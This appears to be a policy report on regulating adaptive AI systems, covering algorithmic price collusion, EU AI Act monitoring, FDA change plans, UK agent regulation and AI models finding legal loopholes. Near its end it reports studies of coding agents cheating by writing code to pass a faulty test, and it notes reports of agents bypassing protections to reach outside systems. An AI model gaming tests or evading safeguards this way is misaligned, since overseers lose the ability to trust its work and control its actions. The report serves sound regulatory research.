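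Gaming a measure sometimes makes the harmful strategy less effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes research by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing strategy adapted to evade successively better detectors but misled other traders less each time. The paper compares this to a spammer who gets past a filter by using strange spellings, which make the message less persuasive. It adds that more sophisticated spoofing might still emerge.

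Calibrated regret offers less protection of this kind, because its result depends on the seller's costs. An auditor who does not know them must accept any plausible figure that makes the regret low. If lunches cost the café £3.50 instead of £2, £4 would be as good as any other price on quiet days and £6 would be the best price on busy days, so the café would pass without changing its prices. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in a market, and that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

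## The view that systems should be monitored and rules adjusted in use

Supporters of continuous monitoring argue that because a harmful strategy may appear only after release, oversight should last as long as the system runs, and the rules should change as evidence comes in. A regulator can replace a measure that firms have learned to game if it notices the gaming and has the power to change the rule.

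A program's behaviour can change after release even if nobody touches the code, because it may keep learning or meet new competitors. Reed and colleagues use the term "runtime behavioural drift" for the shift in an agent's conduct as its interactions accumulate. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar change when they gave their trained sellers new partners. Most of the collusive profit disappeared, then largely came back. An examiner who checked the new pairs at the start would have found much less to object to than one who checked later.

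Monitoring also lets a regulator avoid banning programs that would have turned out harmless. Suppose a program has a 90% chance of saving customers £10 million a year and a 10% chance of costing them £200 million a year. If the regulator allows it and never checks, customers lose £11 million a year on average. If the regulator bans it, customers neither gain nor lose. If the regulator allows it but can detect and stop any harm after a month, customers gain about £7.3 million on average in the first year. The advantage over a ban disappears if detection takes more than about five months, so the case for monitoring depends on how fast the harm builds up.

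### From a log to a revised rule

The bank whose savings program learned to pay 1% to customers who rarely log in, and 4% to everyone else, can illustrate the process.

To monitor the program, the bank first logs each decision, recording the rate, the data the program used and the version that was running. Without the version number, an investigator could not tell whether a change in rates followed an update.

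The bank also sets warning thresholds, which might include a gap of more than one percentage point between the rates of customers with similar balances. This threshold applies whatever causes the gap, but somebody still has to think of comparing rates, so monitoring reduces the need for foresight without removing it.

Alarm thresholds are hard to set. If the bank tracks 20 independent measures, and each crosses its threshold by chance on 1% of days, a false alarm will occur about every five or six days, and staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Requiring two bad days in a row on the same measure cuts false alarms to about one every 500 days, but lets every real problem run for at least a day longer. A program that shifts rates slowly may never trigger an alarm that looks for sudden changes.

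Once an alarm sounds, investigators run a copy of the program on the affected customers' records and change one detail at a time. If changing only the login frequency moves the rate from 4% to 1%, they have found the strategy. This is dynamic testing again, but it is easier than testing before use because investigators can see from the log which decisions to examine.

Meanwhile the bank goes back to the previous version or pays everyone a flat rate. A regulator needs the power to order this before it has proved a breach. Otherwise the program will keep running throughout the inquiry. Some of these orders will be mistaken, which is a good reason to make them temporary and open to appeal.

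Finally, the regulator revises the rule, perhaps by requiring every bank to compare the rates it pays to active and inactive customers. The tactic was a surprise at one bank, but now that it is known, an ordinary rule can protect the customers of all the others.

### Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes most of these steps for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which matters for harms that no single program causes. The provider must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation it prepares before sale.

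Other articles require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and users must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A business that uses a system and has reason to think it poses a risk must suspend it and inform the provider. A provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and national authorities can order this if the provider does not act. The European Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list without a new law.

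The monitoring duty has limits when the strategy is unexpected. The provider designs its own monitoring plan and mainly checks for compliance with requirements that lawmakers already had in mind, such as accuracy and human oversight. The minimum period for keeping logs is also only six months. If a pattern takes a year to become visible, a firm that kept logs only for the minimum period will have lost those from the first six months, when the behaviour began.

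The EU has now revised the Act once, before most of the high-risk duties had started. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments that included a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Supporters of this approach want revisions of this kind, although the harm was visible and people, not optimisers, had devised it. The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including monitoring. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the public-policy scholar Philip Haynes, attributes the changes to a political debate about balancing innovation, competitiveness and public protection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, wanted lighter duties for high-risk systems and considers the amendments "more cosmetic than real", a way of buying time. Adjustable rules can change in response to political pressure as well as evidence,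 and in this case legislators postponed the duties that would have produced much of the evidence.

### Change plans for medical devices

Updates are a problem for any regulator that approves products before sale. Requiring a new approval for every update delays improvements, but if no update needs approval, the product in use may soon be very different from the one approved.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some devices together with a plan for changing them. Congress gave it that power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024. In the plan, called a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new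 application. Changes outside the plan may need one.

For example, a company might sell software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version detects at least 90% of strokes in a set of scans the software has never processed, with no increase in false alarms. The FDA would not need to know in advance what the software will learn from retraining, because each version would have to meet these requirements before release.

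This works well when somebody can eventually establish the right answer, as doctors usually can with a stroke. There is no such answer against which to check a pricing program. A regulator could still apply the idea by letting a shop retrain its program every week if each new version first passes a test such as Harrington's, in which an examiner cuts a rival's price and checks for punishment. But the FDA asks in its guidance for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a change plan makes planned learning safer but does little about a strategy that develops between updates.

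### The UK regulators' statement on personal AI agents

Britain is applying existing law to personal AI agents, which can shop, book and pay on someone's behalf, and adding guidance as problems appear. On 30 October 2026 the CMA, the FCA, the data-protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers how existing law applies to these agents, the work already under way, and how the four regulators will cooperate as more people use the agents.

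Cooperation matters because one agent can fall under several laws at once. An agent that reads a person's bank statements, compares loans and signs up for one could concern the ICO, the CMA and the FCA within a minute. If each monitored only its own part, all three might miss a strategy that crossed the boundaries between them. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of an earlier paper by the four regulators, finds that agents expose gaps that sector-by-sector regulation was not built to address.

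According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA expects businesses to have people regularly review their agents' performance, including how the agents give pricing information and handle refunds and complaints. If an agent's results break the law, the business must promptly change how the agent works.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has begun something close to a full cycle of monitoring systems in use and adjusting the rules. In *AI agents*, Neely (2026) describes the ICO's announcement on 8 October that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. The enquiries followed reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code, which may lead to new rules within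 the existing law. It has not so far found anyone in breach.

This approach depends on firms talking to their regulators, and a regulator that relies on voluntary contact is likely to know least about the firms with the most to hide. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, DRCF (2026) set out what its four member regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the DRCF's complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

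### A simulation of firms that learn the rules

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates the same market under five different regulators to test whether revising rules helps, a comparison nobody can run in a real market. The parameters are invented to make a mechanism visible and are not fitted to any industry, so the results show what could happen under the assumptions but not how large the effects would be in practice.

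Each simulated market has 80 firms, which learn by Q-learning over 240 periods. In each period, a firm picks one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The cheaper strategies generally do more harm. For example, ordinary compliance costs a firm 0.145 and has a harm level of 0.060, while staying just inside the legal limit costs as little as 0.042 and has a harm level of 0.165. A firm's payoff is its profit minus the costs of compliance, changing strategy, expected penalties and damage to its reputation. Firms also copy their competitors' profitable strategies.

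Each firm's conduct has a risk score, and the law sets a limit, initially 0.58. He measures clustering as the share of firms whose score is at the limit or no more than 0.045 below it. These firms formally comply, but with almost no margin. He tracks this separately from the signal that the regulator observes, because a clearer rule makes the signal sharper even if no firm changes its conduct.

He ran each of five regimes 30 times and averaged the results over the last 30% of each run:

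| Regime | What the regulator does | Harm to consumers | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague fixed rules | Never changes the rules | 0.175 | 0.367 |
| Clear fixed rules | Never changes the rules | 0.202 | 0.411 |
| Clear rules, routine updates | Adjusts the limit and the audit rate when harm or clustering rises | 0.194 | 0.409 |
| Clear rules, learning regulator | Learns by Q-learning when to tighten, relax or change the audit rate | 0.183 | 0.382 |
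| Clear rules, random audits and outcome trigger | Also varies its audits at random and steps in when measured harm is high | 0.177 | 0.380 |

Making the fixed rules clearer raised both harm and clustering. Routine updates then cut harm by about 4% but had no reliable effect on clustering, because many firms moved to the new limit. The learning regulator did better on both measures, but it changed the rules almost 13 times as much as routine updating, and real firms would struggle to keep up.

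Combining random audits with an outcome trigger cut harm by about 12% compared with clear fixed rules, and clustering by about three percentage points, with no increase in the expected number of audits. In a smaller set of runs, removing the trigger raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. With neither part in place, raising the audit rate by a third left harm at 0.196. The trigger therefore accounted for most of the reduction in harm, which supports rules about outcomes at least as much as it supports frequent revision.

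The comparison with vague rules is also a problem for supporters of revision, because the best adaptive regime did no better than vague rules that never changed. Harm was 0.177 under the adaptive regime and 0.175 under the vague rules, while clustering was 0.380 and 0.367. This is not a strong argument for vagueness, because the model leaves out courts and differences in legal advice, where many of the costs of vague law arise. The model also assumes that clearer rules let firms adjust faster and copy each other more, and that they change how much harm loopholes do. Making only the enforcement signal more precise produced harm of 0.179 and clustering of 0.376, close to the results under vague rules. Most of the damage from clear rules therefore came from the other assumptions.

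The clustering result also depends on how close to the limit a firm must be to count. When He counted firms up to 0.080 below the limit, random audits and the trigger no longer reduced clustering.

A more basic limitation is that He's firms choose from seven strategies that He wrote, so they can learn to exploit a known limit but cannot find a new strategy. An outcome trigger might still catch a new strategy, since it responds to harm however the firm caused it, but He notes that the trigger works best when harmful conduct is easy enough to observe.

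### The incentive not to look

This view is especially vulnerable when it relies on firms to monitor their own systems, because monitoring can produce evidence against them and so gives them a reason not to look. A rough calculation shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a firm's program has found a harmful strategy worth £3 million to the firm, and a 20% chance that outsiders would discover such a strategy, leading to a £5 million penalty. Without monitoring, the firm can expect to gain 10% × (£3 million − 20% × £5 million), or £200,000. Monitoring would cost, say, £100,000, and if the firm found the strategy it would have to stop using it, because knowingly continuing would be much worse in court. The firm can therefore expect to be £300,000 better off if it does not monitor.

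Firms have their own reasons to monitor their systems, but mainly for behaviour that loses them money. A shop will quickly investigate a pricing program that sets prices so high that customers leave. It has much less reason to investigate if the program and a nearby competitor have settled into not undercutting each other, because that is profitable.

Supporters reply that the law can make monitoring compulsory and punish firms that fail to do it, even if no harm has occurred. An inspector then only has to find a missing log, which is far easier than finding a strategy nobody has imagined. If the firm in the example faced a 50% chance of inspection and a £1 million fine for having no records, ignorance would cost it £500,000 on average, more than the ignorance was worth to it. EU law already requires high-frequency traders to store time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled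 ones, and hand them over when a regulator asks.

This reply is convincing about the need for logs but less convincing about how they will be used. A firm can comply by keeping records that nobody reads, or by choosing warning thresholds that its program will never cross. The regulator can reduce this problem by setting some thresholds itself and giving outside examiners access to the logs.

A regulator can also make it less costly for a firm to find a problem. In American aviation since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach to a scheme run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. Pilots rarely profit from their mistakes, but a firm may profit a great deal from its program's mistakes, so similar protection for firms would have to waive the fine without letting them keep the profit.

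## Can a rule describe a harmful strategy before anyone has seen it?

Pricing research is a good test of how much a lawmaker can foresee, because each description of how sellers keep prices high has left something out. Competition law targets communication, so it misses the Q-learning sellers that learned to punish price cuts without communicating. Harrington would therefore look for the punishment itself. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) goes further and builds the ban into the program by adding a penalty for retaliation to its learning rule. It proves that, with this method, collusion that depends on threats cannot survive as a stable outcome.

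That would be enough if high prices always depended on threats, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that they don't, at least in a simple market. Many economists have assumed that they do, because a seller that keeps its price high without facing a threat seems to be passing up an easy profit.

### High prices without threats

Suppose one of two sellers in a market uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much on average as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. Many standard learning programs have this property. The rival draws its price each round from fixed odds and ignores everything the first seller does, so it cannot make threats. Prices still end up far above the competitive level, and both sellers profit.

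For example, suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them nothing to supply. One customer comes each day and buys from the cheaper shop, or picks a shop at random if the prices are equal. Prices are whole pounds from £1 to £10. (The paper assumes at least 20 price levels, but this example uses ten to simplify the arithmetic.) If the shops competed, the price would be £1 or £2, and neither shop would earn more than £1 a day on average.

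Suppose instead that one shop tosses a coin each morning and charges £10 for heads and £5 for tails. The other shop, the learner, has these options among others:

| Learner's price | Days on which it sells | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| £4 | All | £4.00 |
| £5 | Heads days and half of tails days | £3.75 |
| £8 | Heads days | £4.00 |
| £9 | Heads days | £4.50 |
| £10 | Half of heads days | £2.50 |

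The learner settles on £9 and earns £4.50 a day. The coin-toss shop sells on tails days and earns £2.50. Customers pay £7 on average.

The learner gains nothing by switching. The coin has the same odds every day, so no plan can beat keeping to the best single price, which is £9.

The coin-toss shop could take every sale by charging £8 every day, but only until the learner adapted. The learner's best response to a steady £8 is to charge £7, which leaves the coin-toss shop with no sales, and further undercutting takes both shops down to £1 or £2. Some no-regret algorithms adapt slowly enough for a rival to profit from well-timed price changes. But an earlier theorem shows that if the learner's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, no plan can earn more against it in the long run than the best fixed set of odds. The arrangement is therefore most stable when the learner meets this stricter standard.

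The coin-toss shop can do slightly better than even odds. If the coin lands heads only 45% of the time, the learner still prefers £9, by five pence, and the coin-toss shop's profit rises to £2.75. Once that shop has found the best odds, any daily gain either shop could make by changing its algorithm shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows.

The second shop doesn't need such a clever strategy. If it picked one of the ten prices blindly every morning, the learner would settle on £5, customers would pay £4 on average, and the second shop would earn £1.25, more than it could by competing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove more generally that, against any no-regret algorithm, prices end up high whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing blindly.

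The proof guarantees a blind seller just under 1% of what a monopolist would earn. But in computations for markets with up to 200 price levels, the best fixed odds gave each seller roughly 37% of the monopoly revenue, and customers paid about 74% of the monopoly price. The researchers have not proved that these larger figures hold for every number of price levels.

The model also makes strong assumptions. It has two sellers with identical goods and no costs, and a customer who always buys at any price up to the maximum. After each round, each seller sees the probabilities the other used to pick its price, so the learner can work out what any other price would have earned it. Play continues long enough for the learning to finish. The result survives in a second version, where the more expensive seller keeps some customers, as long as customers are sensitive enough to price. Neither version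 lets customers leave without buying, the option that limits prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated. The 74% is therefore a poor forecast for real shops. The strategy itself is less far-fetched, since a shop with a high list price and irregular half-price sales behaves much like the coin-toss shop.

An examiner applying Harrington's test to these two shops would find no punishment. The coin-toss shop's prices stay the same when its rival's prices change, and the learner only looks for its most profitable reply. Forbidding programs to track rivals' prices might not help either. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) studies sellers that ignore one another. Each tries random prices for a while, estimates demand as if it had the market to itself, and then charges whatever price looks best. Their prices could still end up above the competitive level.

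### Why one compliant seller is not enough

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, disagrees, arguing that collusion needs at least two willing parties and that the learner is behaving competitively. Customers pay £7 whether or not this is called collusion, but the label matters to lawmakers. Even a broad law against collusion would miss the coin-toss shop if Hartline is right, while a law requiring each seller to price competitively would catch it.

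Lawmakers could write that requirement using calibrated regret, which is the extra profit a seller would have made by consistently replacing each price with the best alternative. The learner passes because no other price would have earned it more than £9 did. With its rival at £9, the coin-toss shop could have charged £8 and earned £8 every day instead of £2.50, so its calibrated regret is £5.50 a day. Hartline and colleagues say their audit would also catch the seller that manipulates the learner in the original result.

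The standard therefore has to bind both sellers. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, work out how far this goes in markets where the cheapest seller takes every sale and customers may buy less as the price rises. They assume at first that all sellers have the same costs:

| Sellers in the market | Long-run result |
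|---|---|
| Two, both with calibrated regret near zero | Prices fall almost to cost |
| Two, one with calibrated regret near zero and one that only matches its best single price | Prices can stay high |
| Two, both only matching their best single price | Prices can stay high |
| Three or more, at least two with calibrated regret near zero | Prices fall almost to cost |

Two compliant sellers are enough to keep prices down in a larger market because they undercut each other, and the other sellers must match them or sell nothing. A regulator could therefore exempt some firms in a city with ten petrol stations, but not in a village with two. This protection is probably weaker in real markets, where a seller that charges more usually keeps some customers.

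Unequal costs complicate the result. When Maiti and colleagues simulated two compliant sellers with different costs, prices sometimes fell well below the higher of the two costs, depending on details such as how fast the programs learned. Customers would benefit for a while, but the seller with higher costs might go out of business.

A rule that applies to every seller also applies to incompetent ones. A shopkeeper who charges £10 out of habit fails the audit along with one who has worked out how to steer a learning rival. Hartline accepts that a regulator may struggle to tell them apart and concludes that the rules must cover both, though he concedes that this may be difficult in practice. It would be odd to fine a shopkeeper for pricing badly, so a law that covered bad pricing would need mild remedies, such as an order to change the prices. But a rule that does not depend on how a seller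 arrived at its prices can hardly excuse one who arrived at them by accident.

### Learning rules that lead to competitive prices

A lawmaker could instead approve certain kinds of learning program. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) first ran two standard no-regret programs in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used, and both reached the competitive price. But they could also construct no-regret sellers that reached arbitrarily high prices in a version of the market where customers cannot decline to buy, so the no-regret property was not the reason for the competitive result.

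A property called domination-avoiding keeps prices down. A program has it if it almost never uses a price that some other price has beaten in nearly every past round. The coin-toss shop lacks this property, because £8 beats £10 every day that its rival charges £9.

Two domination-avoiding sellers drive prices down in steps. Some lower price earns more than the highest one whatever the rival charges, so both sellers learn to drop the highest. The next price down is now the highest in use, and they learn to drop it for the same reason. Nisan and Zerah prove that this continues until both sellers are almost always within two price steps of the competitive level. Many familiar methods are domination-avoiding, including every method that brings calibrated regret to zero.

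Q-learning falls outside the safe class because it counts future profit, and so can learn to pass up a price cut that would raise profit immediately. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since "sufficiently clever" programs will fall outside the class and be able to collude. A list of approved methods would therefore exclude programs that plan ahead, and planning ahead is much of what a firm hopes to get from a more capable program.

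The safe methods may also take a long time to work. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two sellers using a common family of no-regret programs reach competitive prices. Their upper bound on the number of rounds this takes includes a factor of about 10⁷⁸ when there are 20 price levels, though the bound is probably very loose. The programs that Nisan and Zerah ran converged in simulation, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports that standard learning algorithms often reach the competitive price when the cheapest seller makes all the sales.

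It is also possible to forbid too much. Some US proposals would suppress even implicit exchanges of information between pricing algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, show that such a ban can conflict with learning to compete. Their simplest example has three actions and conditions that change halfway through:

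| Action | Profit per round, first half | Profit per round, second half | Total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | −25 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single action earns more than zero. A program that keeps its calibrated regret at zero earns at least 25, because it starts with A and moves to B. To do so, it must learn from what has happened so far, which in a market includes the rival's behaviour. A rule that forbade this would forbid the kind of learning that leads to competitive prices.

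Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the example is an artificial worst case, and it is a stronger argument against a blanket ban than against any particular law. They also criticize California's AB 325, but that criticism seems harsh because the law doesn't restrict a firm's own pricing program.

### Why laws are incomplete

Legal theorists had studied this trade-off long before pricing programs were common. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treats the choice as a question of when to spend money working out what the law requires. Lawmakers spend it once, in advance, when they write a rule. Under a standard, firms pay lawyers to predict what a court will decide, and courts bear further expense in each case.

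Suppose a rule about irregular sales would cost £2 million to research and write, and a standard would cost each retailer an extra £1,000 in legal advice. The rule is cheaper if more than 2,000 retailers need that advice. On Kaplow's analysis, rules therefore suit conduct that is common and much the same each time, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. Optimisers don't fit neatly into either group, because automated pricing is common but a particular harmful strategy may appear only once. Lawmakers who paid for research in advance could easily spend the money on strategies that never appear.

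In *Incomplete Law* (2003), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu argue that no legislature can write a law that settles every future case, however much it spends. A law that lists forbidden acts will miss some harmful ones, while one that describes the harm in general terms covers more but leaves people unsure which acts it forbids.

German theft law once had a gap of the first sort. The criminal code defined theft as taking a movable thing, and in the 1890s the highest court held that electric current was not a thing. Parliament had to pass a separate law in 1900 to punish people who tapped the supply. People generally agreed that tapping was wrong. The gap arose because legislators had defined theft before electricity was widely used, not because they were careless.

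Because gaps are inevitable, Pistor and Xu ask who should have the power to fill them. Courts must wait until somebody brings a case, usually after the harm. A regulator can investigate, stop conduct and write new rules without waiting for a case. Pistor and Xu favour giving this power to regulators when the harm could be large and officials can describe the dangerous conduct well enough to supervise it at reasonable cost. The potential harm from optimisers may well be large enough to meet the first condition. The pricing results cast doubt on the second if officials have to describe a method, such as threats, but much less if they can use a benchmark, such as calibrated regret.

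### The reach and uncertainty of a broad standard

Defenders of broad standards reply that lawmakers don't need to describe the strategy. In 1914, Congress gave the US Federal Trade Commission power over "unfair methods of competition", which might cover the coin-toss shop even though nobody had that shop in mind at the time. A broad standard clearly covers more strategies than a list of forbidden tactics.

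The court must still decide who acted unfairly. One shop held irregular sales, and the other looked for its most profitable price. Both are normal business practices, and the harm came from the combination. A judge can't choose between the shops using the word "unfair" alone. A principled answer would require something like calibrated regret, which a legislature could have written into the law from the start.

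Firms meanwhile have to guess what a broad standard forbids. Suppose irregular sales are worth £100,000 a year to a retailer, and its lawyers estimate a 20% chance of a £1 million penalty. The expected penalty is £200,000, so the retailer stops the sales. If such sales hurt customers only when the main rival uses a learning program, many retailers will have given up harmless sales and their customers will have lost the discounts. This uncertainty is also a reason to keep broad standards mostly out of criminal law, where people should be able to tell beforehand what could send them to prison.

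The uncertainty under a standard does shrink, because, as Kaplow points out, the first court decision can serve as a rule for everyone who comes later. That helps more if other firms' programs find the same strategy than if each finds a different one. A regulator could also limit the first case to an order to stop, so that no firm pays a fine for breaking a rule it could not have known, but then the first firm caught using each new strategy would go unpunished.

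Safe harbours, which Hartline and colleagues mention in their 2026 paper, look more promising. A seller that passed a published statistical test would be safe from prosecution, and the broad standard would apply to everyone else. Firms that wanted certainty could get it by keeping good records and pricing competitively. The simulation by He suggests that some firms would cluster just inside any clear limit. This clustering should matter less here than with most rules, because sellers with low calibrated regret price almost competitively if their rivals also pass the test.

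### AI systems that look for gaps in the law

A pricing program optimises only for profit, so it finds a gap in the law by accident, whereas a language model can read the statute and search for gaps. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) tested how well models do this. The name comes from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

Their definition has five conditions. The flaw must be a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact. It must take effect at once, without a court case first. The disruption must come from that discovery and not from a new statute or government decision. It must seriously impair government or another important function of society. And it must take weeks or months to repair.

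Their main example involved people, not AI. In 2017, Australian politicians began to discover that a clause in the 1901 constitution barred them from Parliament because they held a second citizenship, often without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

This is a much narrower category than loopholes in general. A program that overcharges customers in a way competition law doesn't cover would not normally count, because government carries on as before. The research is relevant because it measures the related skill of tracing how the parts of a long legal text work together and noticing where they fail.

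To build the benchmark, lawyers altered real legislation so that it contained a serious flaw but still looked plausible. Each puzzle took a lawyer three to ten hours. The models received the original and altered texts and had to explain, without internet access, what was wrong and why it mattered. Another model graded their answers against the lawyer's explanation. Its grades matched the lawyers' on all 25 answers that both had graded.

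| Model | Flaws found | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0% | ±13.5 points |
| o3 | 6.7% | ±9.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | ±5.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.3% | ±3.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.2% | ±3.4 points |
| o4-mini | 1.9% | ±2.8 points |

The margins are too wide for the ranking to mean much. Diakopoulos (2026) adds in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, a summary of the 2026 journal version, that there were nine puzzles, drawn from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil. Four were not solved by any model, and detection rates on the other five ranged from 3% to 30%.

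All six models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. Diakopoulos expects that even the models tested would do much better with search and other tools. The puzzles were easier than real law because lawyers had cut the texts down to the relevant parts, but harder because each had only one correct answer, while a real legal system may contain many flaws. Professional legal work is still hard for newer models. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the individual criteria on one set of legal tasks but fully completed only 14.2% of the tasks. Those tasks did not involve finding gaps in legislation, so the result is only indirect evidence.

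The same skill could help the people who write laws. Diakopoulos urges governments to run language models over existing laws and new bills to find flaws before anyone exploits them. Drafters have an advantage with a new bill because they can correct it before it takes effect. Repairing an existing statute usually takes months, so the advantage there belongs to whoever finds the flaw first.

### Evidence that would settle the question

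A contest could settle much of the disagreement. One team would write a rule against harmful pricing, using only what is known about today's algorithms. Other teams would then build new kinds of pricing algorithms that the first team had never seen, and train them to earn as much as possible while obeying the rule. Harrington's plan to rerun simulations with certain properties forbidden is a step towards this, but the contest would also need new learning methods.

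The two results that matter would be how much of the overcharge the new sellers recovered and how often the rule wrongly flagged sellers that were competing honestly. A ban on threats would probably do badly, because a team that had read Arunachaleswaran and colleagues could enter a coin-toss shop. The calibrated-regret standard would probably do well in the simple markets that theorems already cover. A more informative test would include hidden costs, sudden changes in demand and sellers that make only a few sales a day.

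A similar contest for legislation would start with an unpublished bill. Sadler and Sherburn suggest drafting a new one with hidden flaws, so that researchers could test AI agents with internet access without the agents looking up the original text. If current models found most of the planted flaws, and some unplanted ones that lawyers confirmed, drafters would have a practical way to close gaps in advance. Researchers could then follow the corrected bill after it became law and count the gaps the models had missed.

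## Can a test before use predict behaviour in use?

A regulator who cannot describe a harmful strategy in advance may still find it by running the program. Harrington's price-cut test and the EU's testing rules for trading algorithms both depend on this. Testing works very well for a program as small as the Q-learning seller, because an examiner can check its whole table, but few of the programs regulators worry about are that small.

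### Inputs nobody tried

Hartline and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who observed in 1970 that testing works well "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". Suppose a pricing program takes 20 inputs, such as stock, season and rivals' recent prices, and each can have ten values. An examiner who tried a million combinations a second would need about three million years to test all 10²⁰.

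Examiners instead test a random sample of situations. If they test n situations and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, and a program that sets a million prices a day could then go wrong 1,000 times a day. Three million clean tests would lower the limit to one in a million. Running that many tests is practical for a pricing program that takes a fraction of a second to run, but not for an agent that works for hours on each task.

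Sampling also depends on the test situations resembling the real ones. Hartline and colleagues doubt that they do for pricing, because live market inputs may differ greatly from those a regulator thought to simulate, and a seller could deliberately hide the inputs that lead to collusion. For example, a program might start colluding only after its rival has charged £4.37, £4.91 and £4.12 in that order. With 500 possible prices, a random sequence of three would have a 1 in 125 million chance of matching.

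### Rice's theorem

An examiner can only partly replace sampling with analysis of the program itself. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. The proof covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack.

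No checker can decide, for every pricing program, whether it will ever charge £10. Suppose one could. Take any program P, and write a seller that in round t runs P for t steps, then charges £10 if P has finished and £5 if it has not. The seller will charge £10 at some point if P eventually finishes, and never otherwise. The checker could therefore decide whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

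The theorem is a limited objection to testing. It rules out a procedure that works for every program, but examiners can still verify particular programs, or whole classes of restricted ones. It also assumes unlimited memory. A neural network that takes a fixed number of inputs and performs a fixed number of steps can be checked in principle, though the check can require far more computation than any computer could perform. A regulator could also require firms to verify their programs, and refuse any program that a firm cannot verify. The practical obstacles are the resources that verification takes and the loss of useful programs that such a regulator would refuse.

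### What an examiner can learn from a neural network's weights

The code of a neural network is short and almost the same whatever the network does. In each layer, it multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The strategy is stored in the weights. A small pricing network with 20 inputs and two layers of 100 units has about 12,000 of them, and nearly every weight affects nearly every price. No single weight holds the response to a price cut the way an entry in a Q-learning seller's table does.

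Vaid found that agents often cheat after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and investigated why using a probe, a simple interpretability tool that relates a network's internal activity to a concept people understand. Vaid recorded the activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with and without a statement that cheating was permitted, and took the difference between the two averages. On a scale from 0 for a model working alone to 1 for a model told that cheating was permitted, models scored 0.49 when shown a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when shown the same cheat without a label. Both scores are well above zero, which suggests that seeing the cheat worked partly as permission, but their margins of error overlap, so the effect of the label itself is less certain.

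A probe can therefore give evidence about a cause that the model's own explanation might omit. But it detects only the concept it was trained to detect. An examiner who hadn't thought of the coin-toss shop would have no reason to build a probe for irregular discounts. For now, interpretability is more useful for checking a suspicion than for discovering a strategy nobody has imagined.

### Agents that behave differently in company

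Vaid's main experiments examined whether results for one agent carry over to a team. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent was honest if it reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed the test, and cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

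Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 4% cheated if they could see only honest work, compared with 94% if they could see a cheating submission that had been accepted. An examiner who tested only single agents would have missed that difference.

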